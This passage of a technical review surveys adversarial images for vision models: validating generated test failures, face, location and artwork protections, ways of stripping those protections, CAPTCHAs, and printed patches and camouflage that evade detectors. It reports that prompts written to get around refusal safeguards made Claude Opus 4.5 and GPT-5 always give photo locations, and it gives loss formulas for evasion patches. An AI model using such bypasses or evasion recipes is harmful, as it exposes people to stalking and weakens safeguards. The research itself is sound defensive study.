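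Each network's score was the overlap between predicted and correct regions, averaged over the categories, with 100 as a perfect score. At a scale of 6, CENet scored 46.8 per cent lower on the guided scans than on the twins. RangeNet++, which was not used in the guidance, scored 40.1 per cent lower. At a scale of 10, the drops were 64.2 per cent for CENet and 58.4 per cent for RangeNet++.

Both networks did badly even without an attack. RangeNet++ scored 18.9 on the unguided twins, and CENet's drop of 46.8 per cent was from only 9.2 to about 4.9. The results for common objects are more convincing. RangeNet++'s score for cars, for example, fell from 68.5 to 31.3. The scores also assume that a guided scan still matches its label map. If the guidance has moved or distorted a car, a network that no longer detects it there may be right.

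*HyperNet-Adaptation for Diffusion-Based Test Case Generation* (2026) tests camera-based object detectors with images from a version of Stable Diffusion fine-tuned on real road scenes.

### Is the classifier wrong, or the picture?

Suppose a developer generates 10,000 pictures and the classifier's label differs from the prompt on 100 of them. A person checks the 100 and finds that 30 are badly drawn, with the requested object missing or unrecognisable. The classifier got the other 70 wrong. Retraining on all 100 with the labels from the prompts would teach the classifier 30 wrong labels.

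If those 30 bad pictures are the generator's only mistakes, it drew 99.7 per cent of the pictures correctly. But a good classifier's label differs from the prompt for most badly drawn pictures and for few of the others, so collecting the pictures where the two differ also collects the generator's mistakes. As the classifier improves, these mistakes make up a larger share of its apparent failures. If retraining halved the true failures to 35, the same 30 bad pictures would be almost half of the apparent failures.

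Wiles and colleagues checked 2,000 of Imagen's pictures, ten from each of 200 categories. They found that 3.95 per cent showed the wrong thing, including 1.45 per cent that showed something not closely related to the requested object, such as a maraca instead of an ocarina. That 1.45 per cent is higher than all three plain-prompt error rates in their table above. Imagen's mistakes must therefore vary by category, and it consistently drew porcupines wrongly. Imagen's average error rate is of little use for correcting the results of one category.

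Searching a generator's latents for pictures that a model gets wrong makes it more likely that some will be unusable as tests, because the search tends to find pictures on the border between categories. *When and Why Test Generators for Deep Learning Produce Invalid Inputs* (Riccio and Tonella, 2022) distinguishes two such problems. A picture is invalid if people cannot confidently assign it to any of the categories. A valid picture may still have changed category, for instance from a 5 to a 1.

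The study asked 220 people to judge pictures from five test generators. For house numbers, on average only 38 per cent of the valid pictures kept their original label. One generator, Sinvad, produced house number pictures that were 90 per cent valid, but only 9 per cent of those valid pictures kept their label. Sinvad had mostly turned one digit into another, so the classifier may have been right in some of the cases counted as mistakes.

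*Benchmarking Generative AI Models for Deep Learning Test Input Generation* (Maryam, Biagiola and colleagues, 2024) repeated this kind of study with newer generators and 364 participants. The table shows its results for Stable Diffusion with the smaller of two search steps.

| Pictures, from Maryam and colleagues | Apparent failures | Valid | Valid with original label | Share of apparent failures (%) |
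|---|---|---|---|---|
| Handwritten digits | 44 | 20 | 6 | 14 |
| House numbers | 66 | 26 | 15 | 23 |
| CIFAR-10 objects | 78 | 47 | 29 | 37 |
| Teddy bears | 86 | 79 | 39 | 45 |
| Pizzas | 71 | 70 | 65 | 92 |

Two people judged each picture, and Maryam and colleagues counted it as valid only if both agreed, so the true shares may be somewhat higher. Because the shares differ widely between categories, developers cannot correct their failure counts by subtracting a fixed percentage.

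### Asking people, or another model

The wording of the question affects the answer. Participants in the 2024 study could choose a category from a list or reject the picture. Zhang and colleagues named the object and asked whether people could recognise it and whether it could serve as that object. Naming a chair makes it easier to see one in a doubtful picture, so asking what a picture shows before revealing the prompt is a stricter test. Zhang and colleagues did guard against careless answers by collecting ten judgements per picture and discarding those of workers who failed hidden checks, such as by answering differently when the same picture appeared twice.

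Human relabelling can also make some of the badly drawn pictures usable. If people agree that a picture meant to show an ocarina shows a maraca instead, the developer can keep it under the new label. The developer has to discard any picture that nobody recognises.

Checking by people is slow and expensive, so Duan and colleagues used another vision-language model, Llama-4-Maverick, as the judge. It first checked whether the original answer was still right for the altered picture and question, without seeing the output of the model under test. In a separate call, it judged that output. It confirmed 81.7 per cent of 148,314 apparent failures and found that the right answer had changed in 14.8 per cent. Most of the rest were invalid or acceptable answers worded differently. Students checked samples of the confirmed failures and agreed with 88.8 to 94.6 per cent, depending on the task and type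 of failure, so some false failures remained.

How well an automatic judge works also depends on how developers use it. In *GenOlympiad* (2026), 117 of the 365 questions about generated pictures needed an answer tied to visible evidence. On those 117, a vision-language model agreed with people 68.4 per cent of the time when asked directly, and 91.5 per cent when the procedure tied its answer to that evidence. Across all 365 questions, three judge models agreed with one another more than 96 per cent of the time, so adding a second judge may catch few of the first one's mistakes.

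### What distances measure

Many studies report an automatic distance instead of asking people. To calculate Fréchet Inception Distance (FID), a program passes real and generated pictures through Inception-v3 without its last layer, which turns each picture into a list of numbers called features. It then compares the mean μ and covariance Σ of the features in the two sets:

FID = ‖μ₁ − μ₂‖² + Tr( Σ₁ + Σ₂ − 2(Σ₁Σ₂)^½ )

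The covariance measures how much each feature varies and how the features vary together, and Tr is the sum of a matrix's diagonal entries. With a single feature, FID is the squared difference in means plus the squared difference in standard deviations. If the photographs have a mean of 2.0 and a standard deviation of 1.0, and the generated pictures have 2.5 and 0.8, the FID is 0.25 + 0.04 = 0.29.

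FID describes a whole set, so it cannot identify one badly drawn picture. It also ignores labels, so the score would not change if a generator drew a cat for every dog prompt and a dog for every cat prompt. Wiles and colleagues' two large sets of generated failures had FIDs of 48.3 and 53.9. ImageNet-A, a set of real photographs chosen because classifiers mislabel them, scored 56.6, and ordinary ImageNet training photographs scored 2.3. The generated sets were slightly closer to ordinary photographs than ImageNet-A was, but these scores don't measure how many of the pictures showed the right object.

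Perceptual distances such as LPIPS compare two pictures by the features a neural network computes from each. They can measure how much an edit has changed a photograph, but a picture made from scratch has no original for comparison. A small distance also does not guarantee that two pictures have the same right answer. Duan and colleagues discarded edited pictures whose features were too unlike the original's, but the right answer had still changed in some that remained.

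Both kinds of distance can mislead if the network that supplies the features is also the target of the attack. An adversarial change alters the target's features, so a picture that looks the same to a person can appear far from the original. Beerens and colleagues gave this as the reason the distance in their digit experiment rose steadily with the share of poisoned training data. The distance can also be misleadingly low when a search includes it in its loss, because the search may reduce the distance without making the picture look more natural to people.

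Checking the images with a separate network reduces this problem. CENet had guided the scans, so Bouras and colleagues calculated their version of FID with RangeNet++ instead. The distance from real scans was 106.9 for the unguided twins, 108.6 at a guidance scale of 6 and 136.1 at a scale of 10, so by this measure only the strongest guidance made the scans much less realistic. RangeNet++ was not a fully independent check, because the attack also transferred to it. Duan and colleagues likewise avoided SigLIP for their similarity check because some of the models they were testing build on it.

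### What would change the decision?

The same kind of search can help explain a mistake. A visual counterfactual explanation is an altered picture that shows what small change would make the model decide differently. For example, if a classifier labels a photograph of a jeep in snow as a snowplough, a developer might search for the closest realistic picture that the classifier labels as a jeep. If the main difference is that the snow has gone, the snow probably caused the error.

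*DocVCE* (2025) lists three requirements: the new picture must look realistic, stay close to the original and receive the desired label with high probability. Its method guides the denoising with one gradient from the classifier and another from a distance. In simplified form, the direction of each push is:

g = ∇ log p(y′ | x) − λ · ∇ d(x, x₀)

Here y′ is the desired label, x₀ is the original picture, d is the distance and λ sets how strongly the method preserves the original. Adversarial guidance uses the same first term. Unlike an adversarial image, a counterfactual may change what the picture shows. For example, turning a smile into a frown is a good explanation of why a model labelled a face "smiling". A faint pattern that only the classifier responds to would also flip the label, but it would not explain the label through anything a person could see.

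*FiRe* (2026) credits DiME with introducing this kind of guidance to counterfactual explanations. DiME is slow because it has to do further denoising at each noisy stage to give the classifier a clean picture. *MaskDiME* (2026) uses the classifier's gradients to choose which regions to edit, so the rest of the picture changes less.

In *Concept-based Visual Counterfactual Explanations with Diffusion Models*, Oueslati, Kirilenko and colleagues (2026) criticize existing methods for needing a separate classifier that works reliably on noisy pictures. They instead build a classifier into the diffusion model and let users switch named concepts on or off, which makes the changes easier to describe. The explanations apply to the built-in classifier, so the method probably suits a new system better than a classifier already in use.

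A counterfactual may change several things at once. If the snow disappears and the jeep also turns red, the developer still has to generate images of the jeep with each change separately to find out which one affects the model's output.

### Retraining on the errors

Wiles and colleagues also tested whether training a classifier on generated pictures it had misclassified could correct its mistakes. They captioned 7,500 ImageNet-A photographs, generated up to 1,000 pictures from each caption and collected 9,536 that a vision transformer misclassified. They then trained the transformer further on 80 per cent of these pictures, mixed with ImageNet photographs so that generated pictures made up 5 per cent of each batch. Accuracy on the remaining misclassified pictures rose from 5.6 to 88.1 per cent, while accuracy on ImageNet fell from 82.6 to 82.1 per cent.

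This shows that a small share of generated pictures can correct errors on similar pictures with little downside. It does not show that the classifier improved on photographs, because the test failures came from the same generator and perhaps from some of the same captions. The classifier may partly have learned what Imagen's pictures look like.

In *When Pretty Isn't Useful* (2026), a ResNet-50 trained only on pictures from Qwen's image generator scored 97.9 per cent on new pictures from the same generator but 9.9 per cent on real photographs. When the training pictures came from the much older Stable Diffusion 1.5, the model scored 79.6 per cent on new pictures from that generator and 45.5 per cent on real photographs. A model trained on real photographs scored 73.0 per cent on the real test set.

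Generated pictures can still improve a model's accuracy when developers mix them with photographs for training. Zhang and colleagues fine-tuned a ResNet-18 on ImageNet plus 111,098 extra pictures, either real or generated, and tested it on ObjectNet, a set of real photographs with varied backgrounds. Accuracy was 21.5 per cent without extra pictures, 24.8 per cent with real ones and 26.1 per cent with generated ones. On ImageNet, the real pictures helped more than the generated ones.

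The experiment used only generated pictures that other classifiers had labelled as the prompt intended. This probably removed most of the badly drawn pictures without human checking, but it also removed the hard cases that a developer most wants to fix. To retrain a model on those cases, developers still need people to check the labels, and they need photographs of the same situation, such as real flies on flowers, to test whether the retraining worked.

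## Can people use adversarial images to protect their photographs and artwork?

People who post photographs or paintings online may want other people's models to fail on their pictures. Researchers have built protections against face recognition, models that work out where a photograph was taken, and generators that imitate an artist's style. All of these work to some degree in published tests. But the owner has to alter the picture before knowing which model will be used on it, and can't take back copies that other people have saved.

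### How an edit changes a face match

A face recognition model turns each photograph into a list of numbers, called a vector. It compares two vectors by their cosine similarity, which is 1 if they point in the same direction and near 0 if they are unrelated. If the similarity exceeds a threshold, the system reports a match. Researchers usually set the threshold so that 1 per cent of pairs of photographs of different people match by mistake.

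A protective edit can aim to lower the similarity to the owner's other photographs (dodging) or to raise the similarity to a chosen other person (impersonation). The main diffusion methods use impersonation. Liu, Lau and Chellappa (2023), in *DiffProtect*, split a photograph into a semantic code, which describes the face's general features, and a noise code, which holds the remaining detail. They then used PGD to change the semantic code within a fixed limit and minimise:

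L = Σ [ 1 − cos( g(x′), g(x*) ) ] + λ · L_sem

Here x′ is the protected picture, x* is a photograph of the chosen person, and the sum runs over surrogate recognition models g. L_sem compares maps of the facial parts before and after the edit. Without this term, the face may take on the chosen person's shape.

Sun, Yu and colleagues (2024), in *DiffAM*, disguised the change as makeup. Their program first removes the makeup from a reference portrait and records how the picture's CLIP features change. The reverse of that change is the direction from a bare face to a made-up one. The program then fine-tunes a diffusion model to apply the makeup to the user's photograph, with the loss:

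L = λ₁ · L_makeup + λ₂ · L_adv + λ₃ · L_vis

L_makeup is lower when the edit follows the recorded direction more closely and when the colours of the facial regions are closer to those of the reference. L_adv is the identity term from DiffProtect, averaged over the surrogate models. L_vis limits the visible change, measured by LPIPS and the pixel difference.

Later methods deal with the denoiser's tendency to remove adversarial changes along with the noise. *Enhancing Facial Privacy Protection via Weakening Diffusion Purification* (Salar, Liu and colleagues, 2025) first adjusts the model's empty text prompt at each step until the model closely reproduces the original photograph. The adjusted prompts also help the model preserve more of the adversarial change. *Diffusion-based Adversarial Identity Manipulation for Facial Privacy Protection* (2025) instead adds identity guidance during denoising.

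Wang, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Flux-Guard*, combine protection with edits that the user wants anyway, such as glasses, lipstick or a new hair colour. In the last five of 25 steps, the program also pushes the face towards the chosen person. The weight of that push depends on the visible damage p:

w = 0.05 + 0.95 / ( 1 + exp( 20 · (p − 0.3) ) )

The weight falls from 0.89 at p = 0.2 to 0.16 at p = 0.4, so the program pushes much less hard once the picture's quality starts to decline.

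The table shows the share of pictures that a recognition model matched to the chosen person. Each figure is an average over four models, each tested with the other three as surrogates. CelebA-HQ and LADN are sets of portraits.

| Matched to the chosen person (%), from Wang, Wang and colleagues | CelebA-HQ | LADN |
|---|---|---|
| No protection | 10.4 | 2.8 |
| DiffProtect (2023) | 58.5 | 39.2 |
| DiffAM (2024) | 75.9 | 70.2 |
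| Salar and colleagues' method (2025) | 78.2 | 73.5 |
| Flux-Guard (2026) | 86.5 | 75.6 |

A protected photograph can match somebody else and still match its owner. Suppose the threshold for a match is 0.24, and a protected photograph has a similarity of 0.30 to the chosen person and 0.50 to the owner's other pictures. The table counts this as a success, although the system still recognises the owner. A stricter test is to search a gallery that also contains another photograph of the owner. The chosen person came first in 58.5 per cent of these searches with Flux-Guard, 33.0 per cent with DiffAM and 15.0 per cent with DiffProtect.

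There is weaker evidence that friends still recognise the person. Two teams (Sun and colleagues; Wang, Wang and colleagues) compared the pictures by eye and with automatic quality measures, but neither method can establish that a friend would recognise the person.

### What happened when researchers retested the face protections

The published rates also depend on how researchers prepare the photographs. A deployed system usually finds the face, rotates and scales it so that the eyes, nose and mouth are in standard positions, and crops the result. *Wrong Input, Wrong Threshold* (Parlayıcı, Aptoula and Saygın, 2026) examined thirteen protection methods and found that none published after 2021 was tested on photographs prepared this way, as far as the available code showed. Most were tested on a shrunken copy of the whole photograph or of a box around the face.

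Ten of the thirteen also used the same four thresholds, which researchers had copied from paper to paper since 2021. Flux-Guard's tests use them too. On whole photographs, these thresholds make impersonation look easier than it is, because they wrongly match 2.3 to 5.4 per cent of strangers instead of the intended 1 per cent. The error rate is higher because the model scores pictures as more alike when they have similar backgrounds and framing.

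When Parlayıcı and colleagues ran DiffAM themselves, it succeeded 31.6 per cent of the time, compared with the published rate of 75.8 per cent. They could not fully explain this gap, so part of it may come from differences in set-up. Correcting the thresholds, with nothing else changed, lowered the rate further to 14.7 per cent.

The researchers tested the effect of realistic cropping mainly on dodging. Repeated FGSM with momentum hid 54.8 per cent of faces when the models received whole photographs, but only 24.4 per cent when the same files went through detection, alignment and cropping. The aligned face is about 1.28 times as large as the face in the shrunken photograph, so the model samples the pixel pattern at different points. The success rate of an attack they designed, which concentrates its changes on the face, fell only from 92.9 to 86.0 per cent.

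A fairly simple remedy is to include the alignment step in the optimisation. When the team did this, the rates with realistic cropping rose to 74.6 per cent for the momentum attack and 98.2 per cent for their own. LowKey, one of the first face-protection tools, had already used this technique, but later methods dropped it. DiffAM's makeup also seems less fragile than pixel noise, since shifting the sampling points by half a pixel lowered its rate by only 1.2 percentage points.

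A harder objection is that someone may examine today's photograph with a better model in a few years. The closest test of this used three modern recognition models that were not used to make the protections. With realistic cropping, the momentum attack lost 90 to 98 per cent of its measured protection on these models, and the team's own attack lost 20 to 69 per cent. Optimising through the alignment step recovered much of the lost protection, but owners can't apply it to photographs that are already online.

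A more basic reason to expect protections to weaken over time is that a picture in which friends can recognise a face still contains the information needed to recognise it. A model that relies on the same features as people should eventually be able to use that information. Cropping out the face removes the information, so no future model can recover the face from the picture.

Someone may also try to remove the protection. Wang, Wang and colleagues tested Flux-Guard and other methods against JPEG compression, purification (cleaning a picture with a generative model before another model processes it) and two kinds of smoothing. Flux-Guard had the highest success rate in each test. *AEGIS* (2025), which protects three-dimensional face avatars, tests a broader set of 49 transformations, including face restoration and simulated social-media compression. These tests do not cover a person's future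 photographs. *Protego* (2025) addresses this by training its protection on 60 per cent of a user's pictures and testing it on a separate 20 per cent.

### Hiding where a photograph was taken

Vision-language models can work out where a photograph was taken from buildings, plants and light, even when the file contains no coordinates. Some providers train their models to refuse requests for a photograph's location, but users can easily get around this. Wang, Li and colleagues (2026) found in *Hiding in Plain Sight* that Claude Opus 4.5 answered only 29 per cent of direct requests for coordinates, but that it and GPT-5 always answered prompts written to bypass the safeguards. Over 94 per cent of the refusals still described the clues in the picture and withheld only the final answer.

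The team therefore altered the photographs, using Stable Diffusion as the tool. Their surrogate was GeoCLIP, a model that gives similar features to a photograph and to the coordinates of the place it shows. The program chooses a false location G′, inverts the photograph to a latent, and adjusts the latent at each denoising step to lower:

L = 1 − sim( V(xₜ), E(G′) ) + γ₁ · L_smooth + γ₂ · L_edge

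V(xₜ) and E(G′) are GeoCLIP's features for the current picture and the false location, and sim is their scaled cosine similarity. L_smooth penalises differences between neighbouring pixels, which suppresses grain, and L_edge keeps outlines from shifting between steps.

The main test used everyday photographs of private spaces with people in them. The table shows how often each model's best guess was within a given distance of the true location, before and after protection.

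| Correct within (%), from Wang, Li and colleagues | 1 km | 25 km | 750 km |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 19.1 → 2.3 | 59.3 → 33.2 | 90.6 → 95.3 |
| GPT-4.1 | 16.8 → 4.3 | 50.6 → 33.3 | 89.7 → 90.2 |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 19.4 → 2.3 | 56.8 → 35.6 | 82.7 → 88.6 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 18.2 → 3.0 | 61.1 → 46.4 | 100 → 94.9 |
| Qwen3-VL Plus | 6.9 → 0.0 | 29.8 → 18.2 | 97.4 → 94.6 |

The protection hides the street where a photograph was taken well, the city only partly and the country hardly at all. Three models placed slightly more of the altered photographs than of the originals within 750 kilometres of the true location, probably because they gave a usable answer more often for the altered ones. For private spaces without people, GPT-5 still placed 63.4 per cent of protected photographs within 25 kilometres, compared with 78.2 per cent of the originals.

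The team tried to hide the country by replacing houses, trees and plants with generated ones. On a small subset, this cut the share of answers that named the right country from 100 to 50 per cent for Claude Opus 4.5, but only to 80 per cent for GPT-5. Ordinary inpainting, which redraws the selected parts of the image without guidance from GeoCLIP, often hid the state or region better but changed the scene more.

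All five models date from 2025, and evidence already suggests that such protections weaken as models improve. Wang, Li and colleagues observed this with GeoShield, an earlier method that changes pixels directly. GeoShield lowered Claude Opus 4.5's accuracy within one kilometre only from 19.4 to 17.1 per cent.

The team also tried to undo their own protection, using photographs they described as the most fragile. Purification cut GPT-5's average error from 194 to 50 kilometres, compared with 20 kilometres for unprotected photographs. Claude Opus 4.5 placed none of the protected photographs within one kilometre before purification and 13.3 per cent of them afterwards. Purification also blurs real clues. On unprotected photographs, it cut GPT-5's accuracy within one kilometre from 20.0 to 6.7 per cent.

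Resizing and JPEG compression raised Claude Opus 4.5's accuracy within one kilometre from zero to 10.0 per cent. The average error also rose slightly, which the team took as a sign that the protection had held. But a few very distant guesses can raise the average while other photographs become easier to locate, so average distance is a poor measure of safety for someone hiding a home address.

To counter purification, the designers suggest simulating it during optimisation, but they have not fully tested this. The current method already takes about two minutes per photograph on a powerful graphics card, compared with 38 seconds for GeoShield.

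### Disrupting a model that imitates an artist

To protect faces and locations in photographs, people can use a diffusion model to make adversarial images that target some other model. Protections for artwork target diffusion models themselves, often with ordinary pixel perturbations made without a generative model.

A common way to imitate an artist with a diffusion model is textual inversion. The imitator collects a few of the artist's paintings and invents a new word. Training adjusts only the numbers that represent the word, not the model itself, until prompts containing the word produce pictures like the paintings. The imitator can then ask for any subject in that style.

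Liang, Wu and colleagues (2023), in *Adversarial Example Does Good*, introduced AdvDM to disrupt this process. AdvDM keeps the diffusion model fixed and changes the painting x by a small perturbation δ that raises the noise-prediction error, which training would lower:

δ = argmax E[ ‖ eps_θ(xₜ, t) − eps ‖² ], with no value of δ larger than ε

Here xₜ is the altered painting x + δ with noise eps added at level t. The program takes 40 PGD-like steps. Each step draws fresh noise and a new noise level, so the perturbation has to work across many noise samples and levels. For the model, the finished painting is unlike any normal picture, and the new word becomes associated with misleading features. Other methods instead change the painting so that its compressed version resembles that of an unrelated picture. *When and Where do Data Poisons Attack Textual Inversion?* (Styborski, Lyu and colleagues,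 2025) places Glaze, a protection tool for artists, in this group.

Styborski and colleagues also found a way to remove much of the protection. At the highest noise levels, the input is almost pure noise, so the model can predict the noise by returning its input. The error is then near zero whatever the painting contains, and AdvDM has almost no gradient to follow. AdvDM's perturbation therefore acts mostly at low and middle noise levels, up to about 600 on a scale of 1,000.

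An imitator can avoid those levels by training the new word only on very noisy versions of the pictures. The team combined this with JPEG compression, which weakens fine patterns, and with a mask that limits training to the object of interest. Compression alone was not enough, but the combination worked against all six protections the team tested. The team reports that the results matched those from unprotected pictures.

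This is strong evidence that textual inversion can learn an object from protected photographs, but weaker evidence that it can learn a painting style. A style covers the whole canvas, so there may be no object to mask, and very noisy images preserve layout better than brushwork. An imitator could still try compression and noisy training with little effort on every painting already online.

Designers have also tried to change what the imitator gets. Lee, Koo and colleagues (2025), in *Targeted Data Protection for Diffusion Model by Matching Training Trajectory*, argue that protections which only spoil the output leave traces of the original person. Their method, TAFAP, makes a model trained on one person's photographs draw a chosen substitute. They first train a model on pictures of the substitute and save its parameters W along the way. They then adjust the perturbation on the protected photographs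 to minimise:

L = ‖ Wᵢ₊ₖ(protected) − Wᵢ₊ₖ(substitute) ‖² / ‖ Wᵢ₊ₖ(substitute) − Wᵢ(substitute) ‖²

Both models start from the parameters saved at step i of training on the substitute and train for k more steps. The loss is low when training on the protected photographs changes the model in nearly the same way as training on the substitute. If the substitute's face appears in pictures a stranger generates, the owner has some evidence of misuse, which a blurry output would not provide.

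The experiments used photographs of faces, not paintings, and protected twelve at a time. The perturbation budget was about 13/255, which is large enough to be visible on smooth areas. TAFAP responds to the problem of leftover traces, but it does not show that a protection can survive the removal method from the same year.

### Adversarial CAPTCHAs

Websites can use the same idea to keep out automated visitors. A CAPTCHA is a test that people find easy, such as picking out the pictures that contain a bus. An adversarial CAPTCHA uses pictures altered so that a program misreads them.

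The evidence on current models is indirect. The location study shows that altered photographs can mislead commercial models from 2025 even if the person altering them never queries those models. However, the same kind of edit barely reduced the accuracy of GPT-5's captions and did not reduce CLIP's accuracy at naming objects, which is closer to what a CAPTCHA tests. The edit was not designed to disrupt those tasks, so a CAPTCHA designed to do so might still work. Duan and colleagues also found altered pictures that caused errors in Qwen3-VL and Gemini 2.5 Flash, but only after trying many variants.

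To keep programs out, a website needs them to fail much more often than these studies report. A program that passes one attempt in ten has an 88 per cent chance of getting in if it can try 20 times. It can also try to remove the adversarial changes from the pictures, or compare several models' answers. But the website can replace its pictures every day and limit the number of attempts.

### Who bears the cost when protection fails

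A person whose protected photograph turns up in a face search will probably never know, whereas a website can see when automated accounts start getting through. Neither the designer of the tool nor the operator of the search loses anything, but the harm to the person can be serious. Wang, Li and colleagues cite the case of a man who used a Japanese singer's selfies to work out where she lived, and assaulted her. Someone at risk of stalking who trusts a protection may post a photograph they would otherwise have kept private.

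When protection fails, artists lose work and have to spend effort proving what happened. Liang and colleagues note that many lack the means to bring a legal case.

Impersonation can also harm a stranger. If an edit makes someone's face match another real person's, a search for that other person may return the edited photographs. Salar and colleagues also tested computer-generated faces as targets. These seem a better choice for a public tool, although a generated face may still resemble a real person.

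## Do generated patterns still work when printed and filmed?

In most physical tests, generated patterns still have some effect, but far less than simulations predict. Many of these patterns are adversarial patches, which are printed or pasted patterns that make a vision model misread the scene around them. Someone can wear one past a surveillance camera without needing access to the footage. Designers usually limit how much of the scene a patch covers, rather than how much each pixel may change.

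Most of these tests target object detectors. A detector draws a box around each object it finds and gives the box a label and a confidence between 0 and 1. The system ignores boxes whose confidence is below a set threshold. If the threshold is 0.5, a patch that lowers the confidence from 0.9 to 0.6 doesn't stop the system from detecting the object.

### Between the file and the camera

Printers mix a few inks and cannot produce every colour that a screen can. Di, Cai and colleagues (2026), in *Does Adversarial Camouflage Really Work on Real Objects?*, measured this mismatch with the non-printable score, which adds up the distance from each pixel p of the pattern to the nearest printable colour c:

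NPS = Σₚ min_c ‖p − c‖

A designer can lower this score by adjusting the colours before printing, or by including the score in the attack's loss. *A Survey on Physical Adversarial Attack in Computer Vision* (2022) reports that an early attack on road signs included it in the loss.

A camera captures less of a pattern's detail from farther away. If a patch 40 centimetres wide spans 100 pixels at 3 metres, it spans 10 at 30 metres, and each pixel then averages a strip 4 centimetres wide. Turning the patch away from the camera makes it look narrower, by about 18 per cent at 35 degrees and by half at 60. If the pattern is printed on cloth, folds can also hide some of it and tilt the rest.

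Adversarial patterns may also work less well in dim light. Di and colleagues wrapped a car in one, and the detector YOLOv5 missed the car in 17.0 per cent of daytime photographs but 7.6 per cent of those taken between late afternoon and twilight. They suggest that cameras record less fine texture in dim light, so detectors rely more on the car's outline. But they report no evening results for the bare car, so the car may simply have been easier to detect in the evening photographs.

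### Averaging over simulated conditions

Expectation over transformation (EOT) tries to allow for these effects in advance. Instead of optimising the pattern for one picture, the attacker averages the loss over many simulated conditions:

minimise over p: E[ L( paste( x, t(p) ) ) ]

Here p is the pattern, x is a photograph of a scene, and t is a random change such as a rotation, a blur or a shift in brightness. L is the attack loss, such as the detector's confidence that a person is present. In each round, the program samples some random changes, computes the gradient for each, and uses the average gradient to adjust the pattern.

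Suppose pattern A lowers the confidence to 0.05 from the front, but only to 0.80 at an angle and 0.85 in dim light. Pattern B lowers it to 0.30, 0.40 and 0.45 in the same conditions. An attacker who tested only the front view would choose A. An attacker using EOT would choose B, because its average confidence is 0.38, compared with 0.57 for A. B also stays below a threshold of 0.5 in all three conditions.

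In *Adversarial Camouflage*, Borsukiewicz, Lunghi and colleagues (2026) call EOT the standard method for physical attacks, but say that the flat, rigid stickers it usually produces fit poorly on a curved, moving face. Designers of patterns for vehicles often use a renderer that draws a 3D model of the vehicle from any viewpoint and passes the gradient back to the pattern on its surface.

### Patterns that look like ordinary artwork

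Early patches had garish colours that people noticed at once. Hu, Kung and colleagues (2021), in *Naturalistic Physical Adversarial Patch for Object Detectors*, searched the latents of a GAN instead of the pixels, so the patch stayed close to something the GAN might ordinarily draw, such as a dog. The search minimises:

L = average over photographs of maxⱼ [ D_obj(j) · D_person(j) ] + λ · L_smooth

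D_obj(j) is the detector's probability that box j contains an object, and D_person(j) is its probability that the object is a person. L_smooth suppresses grain, as in the location edits. Limiting the latent's values keeps the picture natural. Loosening that limit makes the attack stronger but the picture less natural.

In a survey of 24 people, 67 per cent called one GAN patch natural and 75 per cent said the same of another, compared with 8 and 50 per cent for two older patches. The natural look made the attack weaker. On a scale where YOLOv4 scores 100 without a patch, an older patch lowered its score to 12.9, a GAN patch to 50.6 and a plain grey patch to 66.5.

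Hu and colleagues also tested whether training on simulated conditions helped. The table gives the scores of a smaller detector, YOLOv4-tiny, so lower scores mean a stronger attack.

| Simulated change, from Hu and colleagues | Patch trained without it | Patch trained with it |
|---|---|---|
| None | 8.7 | – |
| Rotation in the picture plane | 13.4 | 10.2 |
| Creases | 12.8 | 15.0 |
| Tilt away from the camera | 26.3 | 27.8 |
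| Partial covering | 34.9 | 37.3 |
| All changes together | 63.4 | 60.4 |

Training the patch on a change improved the results for rotation and, slightly, for all the changes combined, but made the other results in the table worse. Under all the changes combined, the patch was hardly better than a plain grey one, which scored 64.7 with no changes applied. Hu and colleagues suggest that the GAN's latent space may not contain an image that works under all the changes combined.

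The patch did better on film, probably because the conditions were mild. Two people, one in a shirt with the patch and the other in an ordinary shirt, stood about two metres from the camera and moved a step in each direction. YOLOv4-tiny always detected the person in the ordinary shirt, but it detected the person wearing the patch 24 to 38 per cent of the time indoors and 43 to 44 per cent outdoors. The same detector was used to design the patch, so the test does not show how well the shirt would work against an unknown detector.

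A diffusion model could take the GAN's place, since an attacker can search its latents too, as DiffAttack does.

In *Unnoticed Yet Effective* (AAAI, 2026), Xie, Ruan and colleagues made vehicle camouflage look natural without a GAN or a diffusion model. They had GPT-4o rate how natural 5,000 pictures of camouflage looked, then trained a network to predict those ratings. Their program starts with a pattern that matches the surroundings and alters it to draw a vision model's attention away from the vehicle, while the rating network penalises unnatural results.

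In simulation, YOLOv8's average precision, a measure of detection accuracy with a maximum of 1, fell from 0.556 to 0.218. The starting pattern alone lowered it to 0.452, so some of that drop comes from ordinary camouflage.

For the physical test, the team covered a toy truck with printed paper and photographed it on asphalt. YOLOv8 detected the camouflaged truck better than the bare one, scoring 0.838 against 0.739. Another detector, Grounding DINO, did worse on the camouflaged truck, falling from 0.922 to 0.802. An older, less natural pattern was more effective against both detectors, with YOLOv8 scoring 0.715 and Grounding DINO 0.619. Xie and colleagues still rank their own pattern first overall, because naturalness makes up half of their combined score.

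### Stop signs on a small research car

Researchers have printed adversarial road signs for years. *Adversarial Examples in Modern Machine Learning* (2019) describes a stop sign with stickers that a classifier read as a 45 mph speed limit sign in a stationary laboratory test. It adds that such signs posed no threat at the time to object detectors, which driverless cars used more often than classifiers.

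Printing seems to weaken subtle changes most. In *Evaluating Adversarial Attacks on Traffic Sign Classifiers beyond Standard Baselines* (2024), researchers pinned printed signs to a wall and filmed them while moving the camera closer. Clearly visible attacks fooled the six classifiers more often than nearly invisible ones. The difference in visibility did not explain why results were worse on film than in digital tests.

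In *Physical Evaluation of Naturalistic Adversarial Patches for Camera-Based Traffic-Sign Detection*, D'Urso, Sakib and colleagues (2026) tested GAN patches against a YOLOv5 detector. They trained the detector on German traffic signs pasted onto backgrounds from the camera of a Quanser QCar, a small research vehicle, and made the patches with an approach like that of Hu and colleagues. The patches lowered the detector's confidence in the stop sign at various distances, sizes and positions. This shows that the effect survives printing, but lower confidence does not by itself mean that the car would miss the sign. The attack also had an advantage because the detector and backgrounds were matched to the test vehicle.

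*Redesigning Traffic Signs to Mitigate Machine-Learning Patch Attacks* (2024) tested patches only digitally and argued that a model would resist the same attacks at least as well in print. Digital tests are therefore a cautious choice for a developer who wants a safe detector, but too optimistic for someone who relies on a pattern to stay hidden.

### Camouflage on a full-sized car

Di and colleagues wrapped a Peugeot 307. They took 394 daytime photographs, some before wrapping it and some about a week later, from several sides and distances and from a rooftop. The table compares the results with those from simulation.

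| Missed detections (%), from Di and colleagues | Simulation, bare → camouflaged | Real car, bare → camouflaged |
|---|---|---|
| YOLOv5 | 28.8 → 59.5 | 3.9 → 17.0 |
| YOLOv8 | 29.2 → 63.2 | 4.7 → 10.5 |
| RT-DETR | 13.1 → 63.3 | 0.0 → 2.5 |

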